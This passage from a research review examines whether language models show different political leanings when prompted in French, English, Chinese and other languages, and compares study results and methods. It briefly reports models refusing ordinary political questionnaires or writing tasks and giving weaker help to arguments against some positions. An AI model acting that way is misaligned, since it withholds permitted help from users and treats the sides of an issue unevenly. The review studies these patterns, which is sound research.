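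Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method in *Demographics and Democracy*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, speeches from the European Parliament and asked them to vote as the speaker would. The models predicted the votes of centrist and centre-left members more accurately than those of the far left and far right. Telling the models the speaker's political group improved their accuracy for the far left and far right, so their errors came partly from failing to infer the speaker's politics from the speech.

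The pattern also varied little between languages. Lerner and Yvon suggest that models represent political features in a form that all their languages share. Confirming this would require methods such as probes of a model's internal activations, because perplexity doesn't show how a model represents anything. The similarity could also come from the texts. The European Parliament sentences have the same content in every language, so a speech full of rare names would be hard to predict in all of them. The manifestos are better evidence because each country's parties wrote their own, but nationalist parties in different countries may share themes and a style that make their texts harder to predict.

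## Do models lean differently in French and in English?

French is useful for testing whether a model's political lean depends on the prompt language. Models are trained on a lot of French text, so if their answers change in French, poor command of the language is unlikely to be the reason. The Political Compass Test also has an official French version. Most of the evidence comparing French and English comes from questionnaires like this one, so it concerns explicit lean.

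### A French speaker or a French question

In a study presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026, Löhr and colleagues compared two changes: giving a model the persona of a "French speaking person" in an English prompt, and putting the statements in French. They measured how far each change moved the model's answers from its usual ones in English, and did the same for German, Italian, Spanish, Polish and Czech. They tested eight models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

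The models could only agree or disagree, and they received the whole test in a single request. Students and three language models decided which way each statement leaned. The scoring follows Faulborn and colleagues: the bias on each side is the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement, and the total is half of Bias(right) − Bias(left), from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The social axis works the same way, from −1 (libertarian) to +1 (authoritarian). Here is an invented example with ten left-wing and five right-wing statements:

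| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing statements: agree, disagree | 9, 1 | 7, 3 |
| Bias(left) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Right-wing statements: agree, disagree | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Bias(right) | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Total bias | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The shift is −0.3 − (−0.7) = +0.4. Only three changed answers moved the model this far to the right, and it is still left of centre.

The table below shows the real results, with the economic figure first and the social figure second in each cell. The last column is the English score plus the shift due to French wording.

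| Model | Score in English | Shift with French-speaking persona | Shift with French wording | Score in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.808, −0.434 | −0.008, −0.027 | +0.242, +0.220 | −0.566, −0.214 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | −0.700, −0.254 | +0.117, −0.120 | +0.133, −0.116 | −0.567, −0.370 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.617, −0.599 | −0.300, −0.214 | −0.283, −0.186 | −0.900, −0.785 |
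| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.825, −0.728 | +0.175, +0.335 | +0.158, +0.472 | −0.667, −0.256 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.917, −0.814 | 0, 0 | +0.083, +0.043 | −0.834, −0.771 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.917, −0.612 | +0.183, 0 | +0.367, −0.087 | −0.550, −0.699 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.917, −0.767 | +0.017, +0.119 | +0.083, −0.071 | −0.834, −0.838 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | −0.567, −0.394 | +0.183, +0.056 | +0.283, −0.143 | −0.284, −0.537 |

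The paper's formula for the shift has the wrong sign. It subtracts the new score from the English score, so a positive shift would mean a move to the left. Gemini 2.0 Flash's economic score in French would then be −0.808 − 0.242 = −1.05, which is below the lowest possible score. The published shifts must be the new score minus the English score, which also matches the interpretation in the paper's text.

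For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the persona made almost no difference, but French wording moved the model's answers in a right-wing and authoritarian direction. Löhr and colleagues call this a sharp shift to the "authoritarian-right". The label describes the direction of the shift, as the model's French answers are still left-wing and libertarian, but less so than its English ones. The other seven models also stay in the libertarian-left quadrant in French.

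Löhr and colleagues describe the two Llama models as the least affected by language. That description fits Llama 3.3, which barely moved. Llama 4 also hardly changed on the social axis, but its economic shift in French was the largest of all eight models.

These numbers reflect very few changed answers. Many of the published economic shifts are exactly 1/12 or 1/10, or sums of the two, which suggests that one changed answer moves the economic score by about 1/12 or 1/10. On the social axis, one changed answer seems to move the score by 1/23 or 1/14. If so, Llama 3.3's answers in French differed from its answers in English by a net total of one on each axis, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's differed by two or three on the economic axis.

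Seven of the eight models were less left-wing on economics in French, but three of them scored −0.917 in English, about one answer away from the minimum, so almost any disturbance, including an awkward translation, would have pushed them to the right. On the social axis, where the models had more room to move, three became more authoritarian and five more libertarian. Löhr and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and give no margin of error for the shifts, so their results don't show whether rewording the English test would have moved the models just as far.

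Some of the shifts aren't specific to French. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved 0.300 to the left on economics when answering as a "French speaking person", and exactly as far when answering as a "man". GPT-4.1 mini became more authoritarian in all six other languages, by between 0.335 (Spanish) and 0.644 (Italian). Löhr and colleagues suggest that models may have learned a general "European" stereotype instead of separate ones for each language. English may also be the exception, perhaps because developers do more of their post-training in it.

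### Why two averages can't settle it

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) also used the Political Compass statements, in more than 30 languages. The models answered in two or three sentences, and a classifier converted each answer into a score between −10 and +10, where negative scores are supposed to mean left-wing or libertarian. One model, apparently a small DeepSeek model, averaged −1.098 in English and −0.151 in French over the 62 statements. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the averages depend on the particular statements, were −2.068 to −0.044 for English and −1.105 to 0.789 for French.

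The two intervals don't show whether the model leans further left in English than in French. The English interval excludes zero and the French one doesn't, but each interval compares one language with zero, not with the other language. Their overlap doesn't rule out a difference, because two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap.

What matters is the uncertainty of the difference between the averages, which is 0.947. If SE is the standard error of each average and *r* is the correlation between the English and French scores across the statements,

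SE(difference)² = SE(English)² + SE(French)² − 2r × SE(English) × SE(French)

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.52 and 0.48. If the English and French scores were unrelated (*r* = 0), the interval for their difference would be about −0.4 to 2.3, so the true difference could easily be zero. With closely related scores (*r* = 0.9), the interval would narrow to about 0.5 to 1.4, and the difference would be clear. A model that firmly rejects a statement in English will usually reject it in French too, so *r* is probably well above zero, but it can't be calculated from the two averages. A paired comparison avoids this problem by subtracting the English score from the French one for each of the 62 statements and analysing the 62 differences.

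Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret here. Nadeem and colleagues say they scored agreement as positive and disagreement as negative, but they don't mention reversing the sign for left-wing statements. If they didn't reverse it, a score of −1.098 would only mean that the model disagreed slightly more than it agreed. Their text also calls the English answers slightly conservative, which contradicts the table.

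### The same statements, compared one by one

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. They sent each statement in a separate request so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and ran the test four times per language. They then compared each model's answers to the same statement across languages.

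They also checked whether the wording of the official French test caused the result. In a second experiment, they replaced the official French version with a new machine translation of the English test. In a third, they reworded the statements in each language by machine-translating them into German and back. The table gives the French score minus the English score, economic first and social second, on the test's usual scale from −10 to +10. A dagger (†) marks differences whose 95% interval excludes zero.

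| Model | Official French test | New French translation | Reworded in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.78†, +4.18† | +5.63†, +3.49† | +2.59†, +3.82† |
| GPT-4o | −0.94, −2.41† | −1.92†, −2.00† | −2.03, −2.42† |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.72†, −0.83 | −1.63†, −0.99† | −3.06†, −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.31, −0.63 | −0.47, −1.00 | −0.50, −0.31 |
| Mistral Large | −1.31, −2.04† | −1.75†, −2.27† | −1.53, −1.67† |

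GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models, shifted by far the most. It was clearly left-libertarian in English (−5.65, −3.87) but near the centre in French (−0.87, +0.31). The other models mostly moved the opposite way, and GPT-5.2, the newest, was further left on economics in French in all three experiments. Anyone who tested only GPT-3.5 would therefore wrongly conclude that French makes chatbots in general more conservative.

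Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that the language doesn't shift all models in a common direction. That is right for the five models together, but if we exclude GPT-3.5 as an older model, 23 of the remaining 24 figures in the table are negative. More recent models may therefore be slightly more left-wing and libertarian in French than in English, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only four models, and Qwen's shifts could all be zero.

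Rewording a statement in English can change a model's score about as much as translating it into French. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared the original English test with the reworded English version, the economic scores of four models moved to the right by between 0.91 and 2.47 points. But some of the French shifts, such as the social shifts of GPT-4o and Mistral Large, kept their direction and rough size in all three experiments, so accidents of wording don't explain them well.

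Small shifts matter most when researchers rank models. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four changed order on the economic axis between English and French, and five on the social axis. Some of these pairs were nearly tied in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were 0.06 points apart on the social axis. But three of the economic reversals and four of the social ones also appeared with the new French translation. An English ranking is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing a model to use in French.

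*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found much less difference between languages, using 239 statements from European voting advice questionnaires, mostly about specific policies. Across six models, answers in French, German, Spanish and Italian did not differ significantly overall from answers in English. The models were significantly more supportive of environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English, but not in French.

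One of the six models was GPT-3.5, which had moved far in French on the Political Compass. In this study, it differed significantly between languages on at most two of eight policy issues. The two studies may have tested different versions of the model, but the choice of questionnaire probably matters too. Weeber and colleagues also started with 15 models and kept only those whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. Models that are sensitive to wording are probably also sensitive to translation, so this selection made a language effect harder to find.

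### How stable are the French answers?

A difference between languages means little if a model's French answers change from run to run. To check this, Hanna and Hanna (2026), in *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, gave eleven models and model versions the Political Compass statements in French 20 times each. For most, the average score settled within five to ten runs. Differences between models accounted for 75% of the variation in economic scores and 82% in social scores, so repeated runs of the same model mostly gave similar scores.

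One exception was Llama 3.1, whose answers to "My country, right or wrong" had a standard deviation of 1.3 on a four-point scale, which means that they often jumped from one end to the other. A single French run of such a model could give almost any impression of its patriotism. Claude is missing from the results because it refused the prompt, which forbade explanations and told the model not to answer as a neutral observer.

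The models were again mostly left-wing and libertarian, but the study can't show whether French influenced this, because every run was in French. For the same reason, language can't explain any of the differences measured. Comparing the scores with published English ones wouldn't isolate the effect of language, because the prompt, model versions and test dates would also differ. To do that, Hanna and Hanna would have needed to run the same prompt in English on the same models.

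The study suggests that most models need slightly more runs for a stable average than the four per language that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used. However, every shift on the official tests with a 95% interval that excludes zero was more than twice as large as its standard deviation between runs, so chance variation is unlikely to explain those shifts.

### Swiss referendums in German and French

Swiss referendums let researchers test models on real decisions in several languages, because the government publishes the same information booklet for each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, on 48 federal referendums from 2021 to 2026. The models had to vote yes or no after reading either the booklet's short summary, the summary with background, or the full text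 with the arguments of both sides.

The study's 66 models answered the Smartvote questionnaire only in German, and agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On the referendums, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, the Centre and the Liberals. The eight models with usable votes agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

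Caution may be part of the reason. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that usually votes no will agree with them less, whatever its politics. Similarly, a shift between French and English on an abstract questionnaire may not appear when the model votes on a specific proposal.

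Consistency across the four languages varied widely by model. With the short summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral's inconsistency came mainly from Italian and Romansh. It voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 19% in French, but on 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, where it also refused to answer 42% of the time. The largest gaps between German and French were about 11 points. Grok voted yes more often in French (17% against 6%), and Llama 4 Maverick voted yes more often in German (65% against 54%).

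French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, particularly on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union. The gaps between the models' French and German answers were not largest on the referendums that divided the two groups, though they should have been if prompting in French made a model answer more like a French-speaking Swiss voter. The correlation between the models' gaps and the voters' gaps was −0.23 and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). With 48 referendums, the study had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so it could have missed a weak positive correlation, although its estimate was negative.

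Language also affected whether the models answered at all. With the two longer versions of the booklet, Grok refused 50–73% of the questions in French and 22–27% in German. This difference doesn't appear in a comparison of yes and no votes. Refusals also varied with the length of the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions with short summaries but only 13% of those with the full text, and the study left it out of the voting results.

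The study has no English prompts, so it doesn't show how French answers differ from English ones. The title and date of each vote stayed in German in all four versions, so even the French prompts were partly German, which may have made the languages look more alike. GPT-5.4's consistency could partly come from memory, since its votes matched the actual outcome 98% of the time and a remembered result would be the same in any language. Models with known release dates did about as well on votes held after their release, which they couldn't have memorised, but there were few such votes.

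### Opinions about countries

Asking in French may matter more for questions about countries than for questions about policies. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how favourable 14 models were to different countries in English, French and Chinese. All four Chinese-made models were less favourable to China in French than in English. The researchers also say that French brings out a preference for France in Mistral, the only French-made model tested. They present this only as proof that a developer's own language can have this effect, because one model can't show how common it is.

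An earlier study, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), tested models in English on disputes between countries, then repeated the experiments in French, Russian and Chinese. The results differed only marginally. The study used machine translation and different models, so the two findings can both be right.

### Size, direction and consistency

The shifts between English and French are usually modest. In Löhr and colleagues' results, the average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.20 on the economic axis and 0.17 on the social axis, or 8–10% of the length of the scale. For the four models other than GPT-3.5 that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested, the official French version moved scores by an average of 1.1 and 1.5 points on the two axes, or 5–7% of the length of that study's scale. The scales aren't equivalent, because one allows only "agree" and "disagree" and the other also counts strength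 of opinion, but both sets of results suggest a change of degree. Of the 13 models in the two studies, only GPT-3.5 left the libertarian-left quadrant in French.

Studies disagree on whether models lean further left in French or in English. Two studies have paired French and English scores. In one, most models were less left-wing on economics in French, while in the other, most of the recent models were more left-wing in French. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) agrees with the first, reporting that every model it tested gave its most libertarian-left answers in English. No model appears in both sets of paired scores, so the disagreement could come from the models, the answer format or the scoring. Running both procedures on the same few current models would show which of these is responsible.

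Consistency depends more on the model than on the language. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 hardly changed, while GPT-4.1 mini changed a lot, and successive OpenAI models moved in opposite directions. There is less evidence on implicit lean, but it doesn't suggest a large gap either. When Elbouanani and colleagues swapped politicians' names in identical sentences, the models' biases were strong in both English and French. English and French may be too similar to reveal much, since both are Western European languages with plenty of training text. Across 16 languages, *Clash of Languages* found that the prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in models' neutral texts as the choice of model did.

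## How much does the language of the question matter across many languages?

A comparison that goes beyond English and French has to include other scripts and languages with much less training text, and it needs a measure that works in all of them. Fixed questionnaires are poorly suited to this because translating a statement may change its political weight. *Clash of Languages* instead compares each model's neutral writing on a topic with what the same model writes for and against it in the same language.

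### An axis made from the model's own texts

The researchers tested 11 models that were in use in early 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large. The 16 languages belong to nine families and include English, French, Thai and Swahili. The 14 topics include immigration, crime, healthcare and AI regulation. Each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral on every topic in every language. The researchers call each combination of model, language and topic a *cell*. There are 11 × 16 × 14 = 2,464 cells, and the models wrote 73,914 passages in all.

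Each request combines interchangeable phrases, as in "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." The sentence pattern, the aspect of the topic ("mitigation") and the stance word ("supporting") each have five versions, giving 125 possible requests per side. Neutral requests use words such as "about" or "regarding" instead of "supporting". The researchers drew ten requests at random for each side, so no two texts in a cell answer the same request.

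They then located the neutral texts in four steps:

1. Three embedding models, which represent the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, process every passage.
2. For each cell, a probe (a simple classifier) learns to tell the ten texts in favour from the ten against by their numbers.
3. The probe estimates the probability *p* that a neutral text belongs with the texts in favour. The text's score is 2*p* − 1, so it runs from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour).
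4. The researchers put the scores from the three embedding models on a common scale and average them. The mean of the ten neutral texts is the cell's *neutral point*.

For example, if the probe gives a neutral text a 70% chance of belonging with the texts in favour, the text scores 0.4 in step 3.

With this method, nobody has to decide what a neutral text in Thai should look like. But the neutral point has no fixed political direction, and it can stay the same despite a shift that affects all three kinds of text. For example, if a model's texts for, against and about immigration were all harsher in Thai than in English, its neutral point might not change. Some of the positions in the prompts are also vague. On healthcare, they are for or against "medical services", and on public transport, they are for or against "urban mobility". Few people oppose either, so it is hard to say what a political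 lean towards them would be.

Three people rated neutral texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, each working in languages they spoke as native or bilingual speakers. Their ratings of individual texts correlated only weakly to moderately with the probe's scores (0.31 to 0.37), while the two English raters' scores correlated at 0.64 with each other. The correlation with the probe was higher for topic averages (0.51 to 0.77), so the method is usable for broad patterns but not for judging a single text.

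### Where the variation comes from

The researchers split the variation in the neutral texts' scores by source:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Different prompts within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language, in the same direction on every topic | 1.0% |
| Language, in a direction that depends on the topic | 6.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or combined with language or topic | 1.4% |

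Everything below the top row is systematic variation, which adds up to about 12% of all variation. The two language rows account for 62% of this systematic part (7.4 of 12 points), topic for 26%, and the model row for 12%, which gives the five-to-one ratio between language and model. The researchers counted every combination involving the model towards the model's share, even combinations with language, so this grouping doesn't exaggerate the role of language.

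For someone who makes a single request, the exact prompt therefore matters far more than the language or the model. Some variation between prompts is expected, since a report on the cost of renewable energy should differ from an editorial on its environmental benefits. But the sentence pattern, aspect and stance word together explained only 6% of the variation within cells. Randomness in the models' output explained almost none of it. When the researchers set that randomness to zero for five of the models, the share of variation within cells fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%.

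A small systematic difference between languages on a given topic can still matter for a chatbot with millions of users, because it does not cancel out over many requests as differences between prompts largely do.

### No language leans the same way on every topic

The table shows neutral points for five topics and five languages, averaged over the 11 models. Zero is the average of all 16 languages on each topic. A positive number means the neutral texts were closer than average to the models' own case in favour.

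| Topic | English | French | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | −0.25 | +0.71 | −0.96 | +0.05 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | +0.47 | +0.43 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Climate change | +0.28 | −0.15 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Healthcare | −0.70 | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| Public transport | −0.23 | +0.31 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.81 |

Neutral texts about immigration were closer to the case against in English than in French, but the reverse was true for climate change. Neither language can therefore be called more conservative, and a single correction for each language wouldn't fix the differences.

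The gap between Arabic and Japanese on democracy is the widest in the experiment. The models' neutral Arabic texts resemble their own Arabic arguments for democracy more than their neutral Japanese texts resemble their Japanese ones, but this doesn't show that the models promote democracy more in Arabic.

The researchers expected language to matter more for topics that involve values, such as religion and gender, than for technical ones. They found no significant difference, with language accounting for 8.1% of the variation on value topics and 7.1% on technical ones. One of the widest gaps between languages was on public transport, where all 11 models were closer to the case in favour in Chinese than in Portuguese. Deep cultural disagreement probably doesn't explain that gap.

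The pattern was similar across models from five countries. On average, each model's results had a correlation of 0.61 with the mean of the other ten, and the researchers calculate that this would be about 0.9 without sampling noise. Switching to another company's model therefore doesn't remove the differences between languages. The models may have learned similar associations from similar texts, but the shared pattern could also come from the translated prompts, which were the same for every model.

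### Less help for one side

*Clash of Languages* also measures whether the models helped both sides equally well. Using Anthropic's method of paired requests, a judge model compared 12,318 pairs of texts, one for and one against the same topic, and rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. In the uneven pairs, the text in favour was better 11.5 times as often as the text against.

Uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where they made up between 25% and 40% of pairs. On these topics, the case in favour (of "gender policies", "migration flows" or "environmental policies") is usually the progressive one. Less than 18% of pairs were uneven on every other topic, including crime and the military, where the case in favour is more often conservative. The share of uneven pairs ranged from 0.4% for Gemini 3 Flash to about 31% for Aya Expanse 32B, but all 11 models did worst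 on the same three topics.

The overall rate of uneven pairs depends on how strict the judge is. On a smaller set of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated 14.1% as uneven and GPT-5.4 mini only 2.8%. The researchers read 12 of the pairs on which they disagreed and sided with Gemini on 11. In some of these pairs, the model being judged had listed the arguments against a policy, as the user asked, and then rebutted each one.

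The researchers confirmed only 790 outright refusals, about 1% of all responses. GPT-5.4 mini (366), Solar Pro 3 (199) and Qwen Plus (100) accounted for 84% of them. Of all the refused requests, 554 were for a text against something, 194 for a text in favour and 42 for a neutral text. Refusals can't explain all of the unevenness, because models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on the three worst topics.

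Language had less influence on this kind of bias, changing its size but not its direction. In all 16 languages, the models added more caveats and counterarguments to texts against a position than to texts in favour. The difference ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale. In English and German it was about 1.6 times the average, while in Swahili and Japanese it was among the smallest.

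### Questionnaires in up to 33 languages

Studies of explicit lean also find differences between languages. The widest of these, *Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025), gave the Political Compass Test to 15 models in the official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. It also ran the test in English with prompts that assigned the model a nationality, using openings such as "As a French citizen".

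For each model, Helwe and colleagues calculated the average position on the chart and how far individual results lay from it. The typical distance was 3.15 points across languages and 1.24 across nationalities. They conclude that language affects models more than nationality does.

The figure for language probably includes errors. Helwe and colleagues translated the test by machine, and they suspect the translation is why every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement in Thai. Although they had checked whether each model could translate a text into a language and back, no model completed the test in more than 28 of the 33 languages.

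Weak language skills may have contributed as well. The models averaged (−3.14, −3.21) on the economic and social axes when they answered in English with a nationality, but (−1.24, −1.93) across languages. A model that understands the statements poorly will answer more randomly, which pulls its score towards the centre. This could explain some of the apparent moderation in other languages.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* uses the test's official versions in 14 languages instead of machine-translating the statements. It tests seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families with 11 versions of the instruction, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". Because the statements stayed the same, the experiment can show whether a difference between languages persists when the instruction is reworded, but not when the statements are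 translated differently.

For Aya Expanse 32B, 53 of the 91 possible pairs among the fourteen languages still differed significantly on the social axis, and 44 did on the economic axis. For Qwen 3 8B, only 16 and 13 did. The researchers suggest that larger models develop more distinct political leanings in each language.

A simpler explanation is that larger models answer more consistently. The large Aya model's scores for nearly all languages lay close together in the libertarian-left quadrant, while the small model's scores were spread over several quadrants. If a model's answers hardly vary within each language, a statistical test can detect even a small gap between languages. The number of language pairs with significant differences is therefore a poor measure of how much the language matters.

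### Small shifts that look large

How important a language effect seems also depends on what researchers compare it with. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice questionnaire, before the 2025 federal election. Open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) responded to its 38 statements in German and in an English translation by native German speakers.

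To get a single score, they turned each model's agreement with five parties into an imaginary parliament and averaged the parties' positions:

Score = Σ (position × seats) / total seats

The positions follow the seating order in the Bundestag: −1 for the Left, −0.5 for the Social Democrats, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the Christian Democrats and 1 for the far-right AfD. In an invented example, a model's agreement gives the Left 25% of the seats, the Social Democrats 22%, the Greens 22%, the Christian Democrats 17% and the AfD 14%. The score is −0.25 − 0.11 + 0 + 0.085 + 0.14 = −0.135, a left lean of 13.5%.

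This was also the models' actual average in German, compared with 15.0% in English. Individual models shifted by an average of 3.5 percentage points between the two languages, but some of the shifts cancelled out. Model size mattered more than language, with an average left lean of 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 22% for the largest. The scale puts the Greens at the centre, so agreement with them doesn't count as left-wing. A different order of parties would change the figures.

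Part of the language difference came from neutral answers. One model, Simplescaling S1, answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English. Exler and colleagues think this reflects a political preference that depends on the language, but a model could also be more likely to take a side in English regardless of the topic.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion, as a study of Spanish and English shows. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official Spanish and English versions of the Political Compass Test. The models answered neutrally and as supporters of five Argentine political movements, and the results are averages over all six roles. The table gives the Spanish score minus the English score, and a dagger (†) marks differences whose 95% interval excludes zero.

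| Model | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.05† | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | −0.28† | −0.33† |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.32 | −0.58† |
| Qwen | +0.59† | +0.38† |
| Mistral | +0.13 | −0.07 |

GPT-3.5's economic shift equals 88% of the average distance between the three OpenAI models in English, but only 6% of the range of economic scores in the experiment. The shift is large enough to reverse the order of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but no model's average left the libertarian-left quadrant. The 88% figure would be smaller if the comparison included models that were further apart.

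### English and Chinese writing requests

Political differences between languages are easier to interpret when the issues are specific. Lim and Röttger drew 60 issues from 13,374 news articles, 30 about China from American media and 30 about the United States from Chinese media. They combined each issue with 100 writing tasks from IssueBench and three ways of framing the issue, in both English and Chinese, which gave 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the stance of each response, and its labels matched those of human annotators about equally well in the two languages.

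The table shows the share of texts in favour minus the share against, in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
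| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On issues concerning China, all four models were more favourable in Chinese than in English, and three of them went from mostly critical to mostly favourable. The shifts of 17 to 43 points were much larger than the differences between the models in English. Newer models have since replaced these, but this is some of the clearest evidence that the prompt language can change an implicit lean.

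The results for American issues are less clear. Lim and Röttger conclude that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts favour China, but both American models wrote more positively about the American issues in Chinese. This is probably because some of these issues are about China, such as its use of giant pandas in diplomacy or its closer ties with Russia against the United States. A positive text about either doesn't favour the United States, so the totals combine positive texts with opposite political leanings.

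Lim and Röttger also compared the effect of language with that of the developer's country, using a measure of how much two sets of stance labels differ (0 means they are identical). The average difference was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so language mattered only about a fifth more. Language mattered most for Chinese domestic politics, while the developer's country mattered more for many American issues, such as US influence in Latin America.

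### Is it the language or the translation?

Translating a prompt can change its meaning. In American politics, for example, "liberal" usually means left of centre, but the French *libéral* often describes a supporter of free markets. If a model answered two versions of a question differently because of this word, both answers would reflect its correct meaning in each language. Machine translation can also introduce errors. Lerner and Yvon cite *Biases in translation* by Nazanin Shafiabadi and François Yvon, which assesses how opinions become distorted in machine-translated texts.

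Lim and Röttger carefully translated their issues by hand, but some of the pairs still differ in tone. They rendered "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" with *zhiguo zhi dao*, a dignified phrase meaning "the way of governing a country". "Foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation in English, but the literal Chinese version doesn't necessarily. For several models, both issues were among those with the largest differences between languages. Wording can't easily explain why all four models shifted in the same direction across 30 issues, but it could explain part of the shift.

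The same concern affects the main result of *Clash of Languages*. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the 1,770 short phrases needed for the prompts once for each language, and all 11 models received the same translations. If the Chinese phrase for "urban mobility" sounds more positive than the Portuguese one, every model's neutral point could shift on that topic only. This would look the same as the effect the researchers found, which depends on the topic and is shared by all models.

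They checked the translations with other models, one of which gave 88.9% of the phrases its highest rating for equivalence. None of the 124 phrases that failed two kinds of check was a topic or a position, and most were stance words. The checking model flagged 29 of the 225 stance words as possibly expressing the wrong direction. Human reviewers have not yet finished checking these.

The researchers also estimated how much wording could matter, by comparing near-synonyms within the same language. On average,

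- swapping one stance word for another moved the neutral point by 0.163
- changing the language moved it by 0.284
- changing the model moved it by 0.085

Language had the largest effect, too large for a change of one stance word to explain. But replacing a word with a synonym moved the neutral point almost twice as far as switching models did. A new translation could also change the topic, position and aspect all at once, and the experiment doesn't test how far that would move the result. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a second, independent translation to separate the effect of language from that of wording.

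In a later questionnaire experiment, Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements. The models' average answers to the original and reworded versions were closely correlated in English, Spanish and French (0.92 to 0.94). Answers still shifted with the language, but the size and sometimes the direction of the shifts changed with the wording. The results are therefore stronger evidence that language has an effect than they are for any particular estimate of it.

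A stronger design would use good translations and vary both the language and the format of the questions. According to *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), Labat and colleagues (2026) do this with human-translated survey questions, varying the order of the answer options and the symbols that label them. If reordering the options changes the answers as much as switching languages does, the language effect may be no more than ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

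*Same Judgment, Different Yes* also points out that none of these studies varies both how the question asks for agreement and which political direction the statement favours. As a result, a model that says "yes" more readily in one language can seem to have different politics in that language.

### Why some studies find that the model matters more

Weeber and colleagues found many significant differences between models and very few between languages, the reverse of the result in *Clash of Languages*. This is partly because they compared only five Western European languages and kept only the models with stable answers.

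Averaging across topics can also hide the effect of language. In *Clash of Languages*, about six sevenths of that effect depends on the topic. A study that combines all topics into one left–right score would miss most of it, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. This would explain why Weeber and colleagues found a difference on environmental protection but not overall.

The studies also compare models in different ways. Exler and colleagues compare models of very different sizes, so the differences between models are large. Lim and Röttger pool the models from each country, which hides differences between, say, GPT-4o-mini and Llama. *Clash of Languages* measures each model against its own texts, so a model that is more conservative than the others in everything it writes may not stand out. A ratio such as five to one therefore applies only to the models, languages and measure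 used to calculate it.

Some models are much more sensitive to language than others. In the Swiss referendum experiment, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compared eight models' votes in every pair of the four national languages. Only seven of these 48 comparisons showed a significant difference, four for Mistral and three for Llama. Mistral voted yes 82% of the time in Romansh, but that figure is based on only about 28 usable answers and would fall to about 48% if refusals counted as no. In *Clash of Languages*, language explained 5.0% of the variation for Gemini 3 Flash and 12.6% for Solar Pro 3. Models that varied more between languages tended to be less even-handed (correlation −0.65), though with only 11 models the true relationship could be much weaker.

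### Inconsistency or local debate?

A difference between languages isn't necessarily a fault. A balanced text about healthcare might reasonably discuss private insurance in English and waiting lists in Portuguese, because the readers probably live with different systems. *Clash of Languages* accepts this but argues that its measure already allows for such differences, because it compares each neutral text with arguments in the same language.

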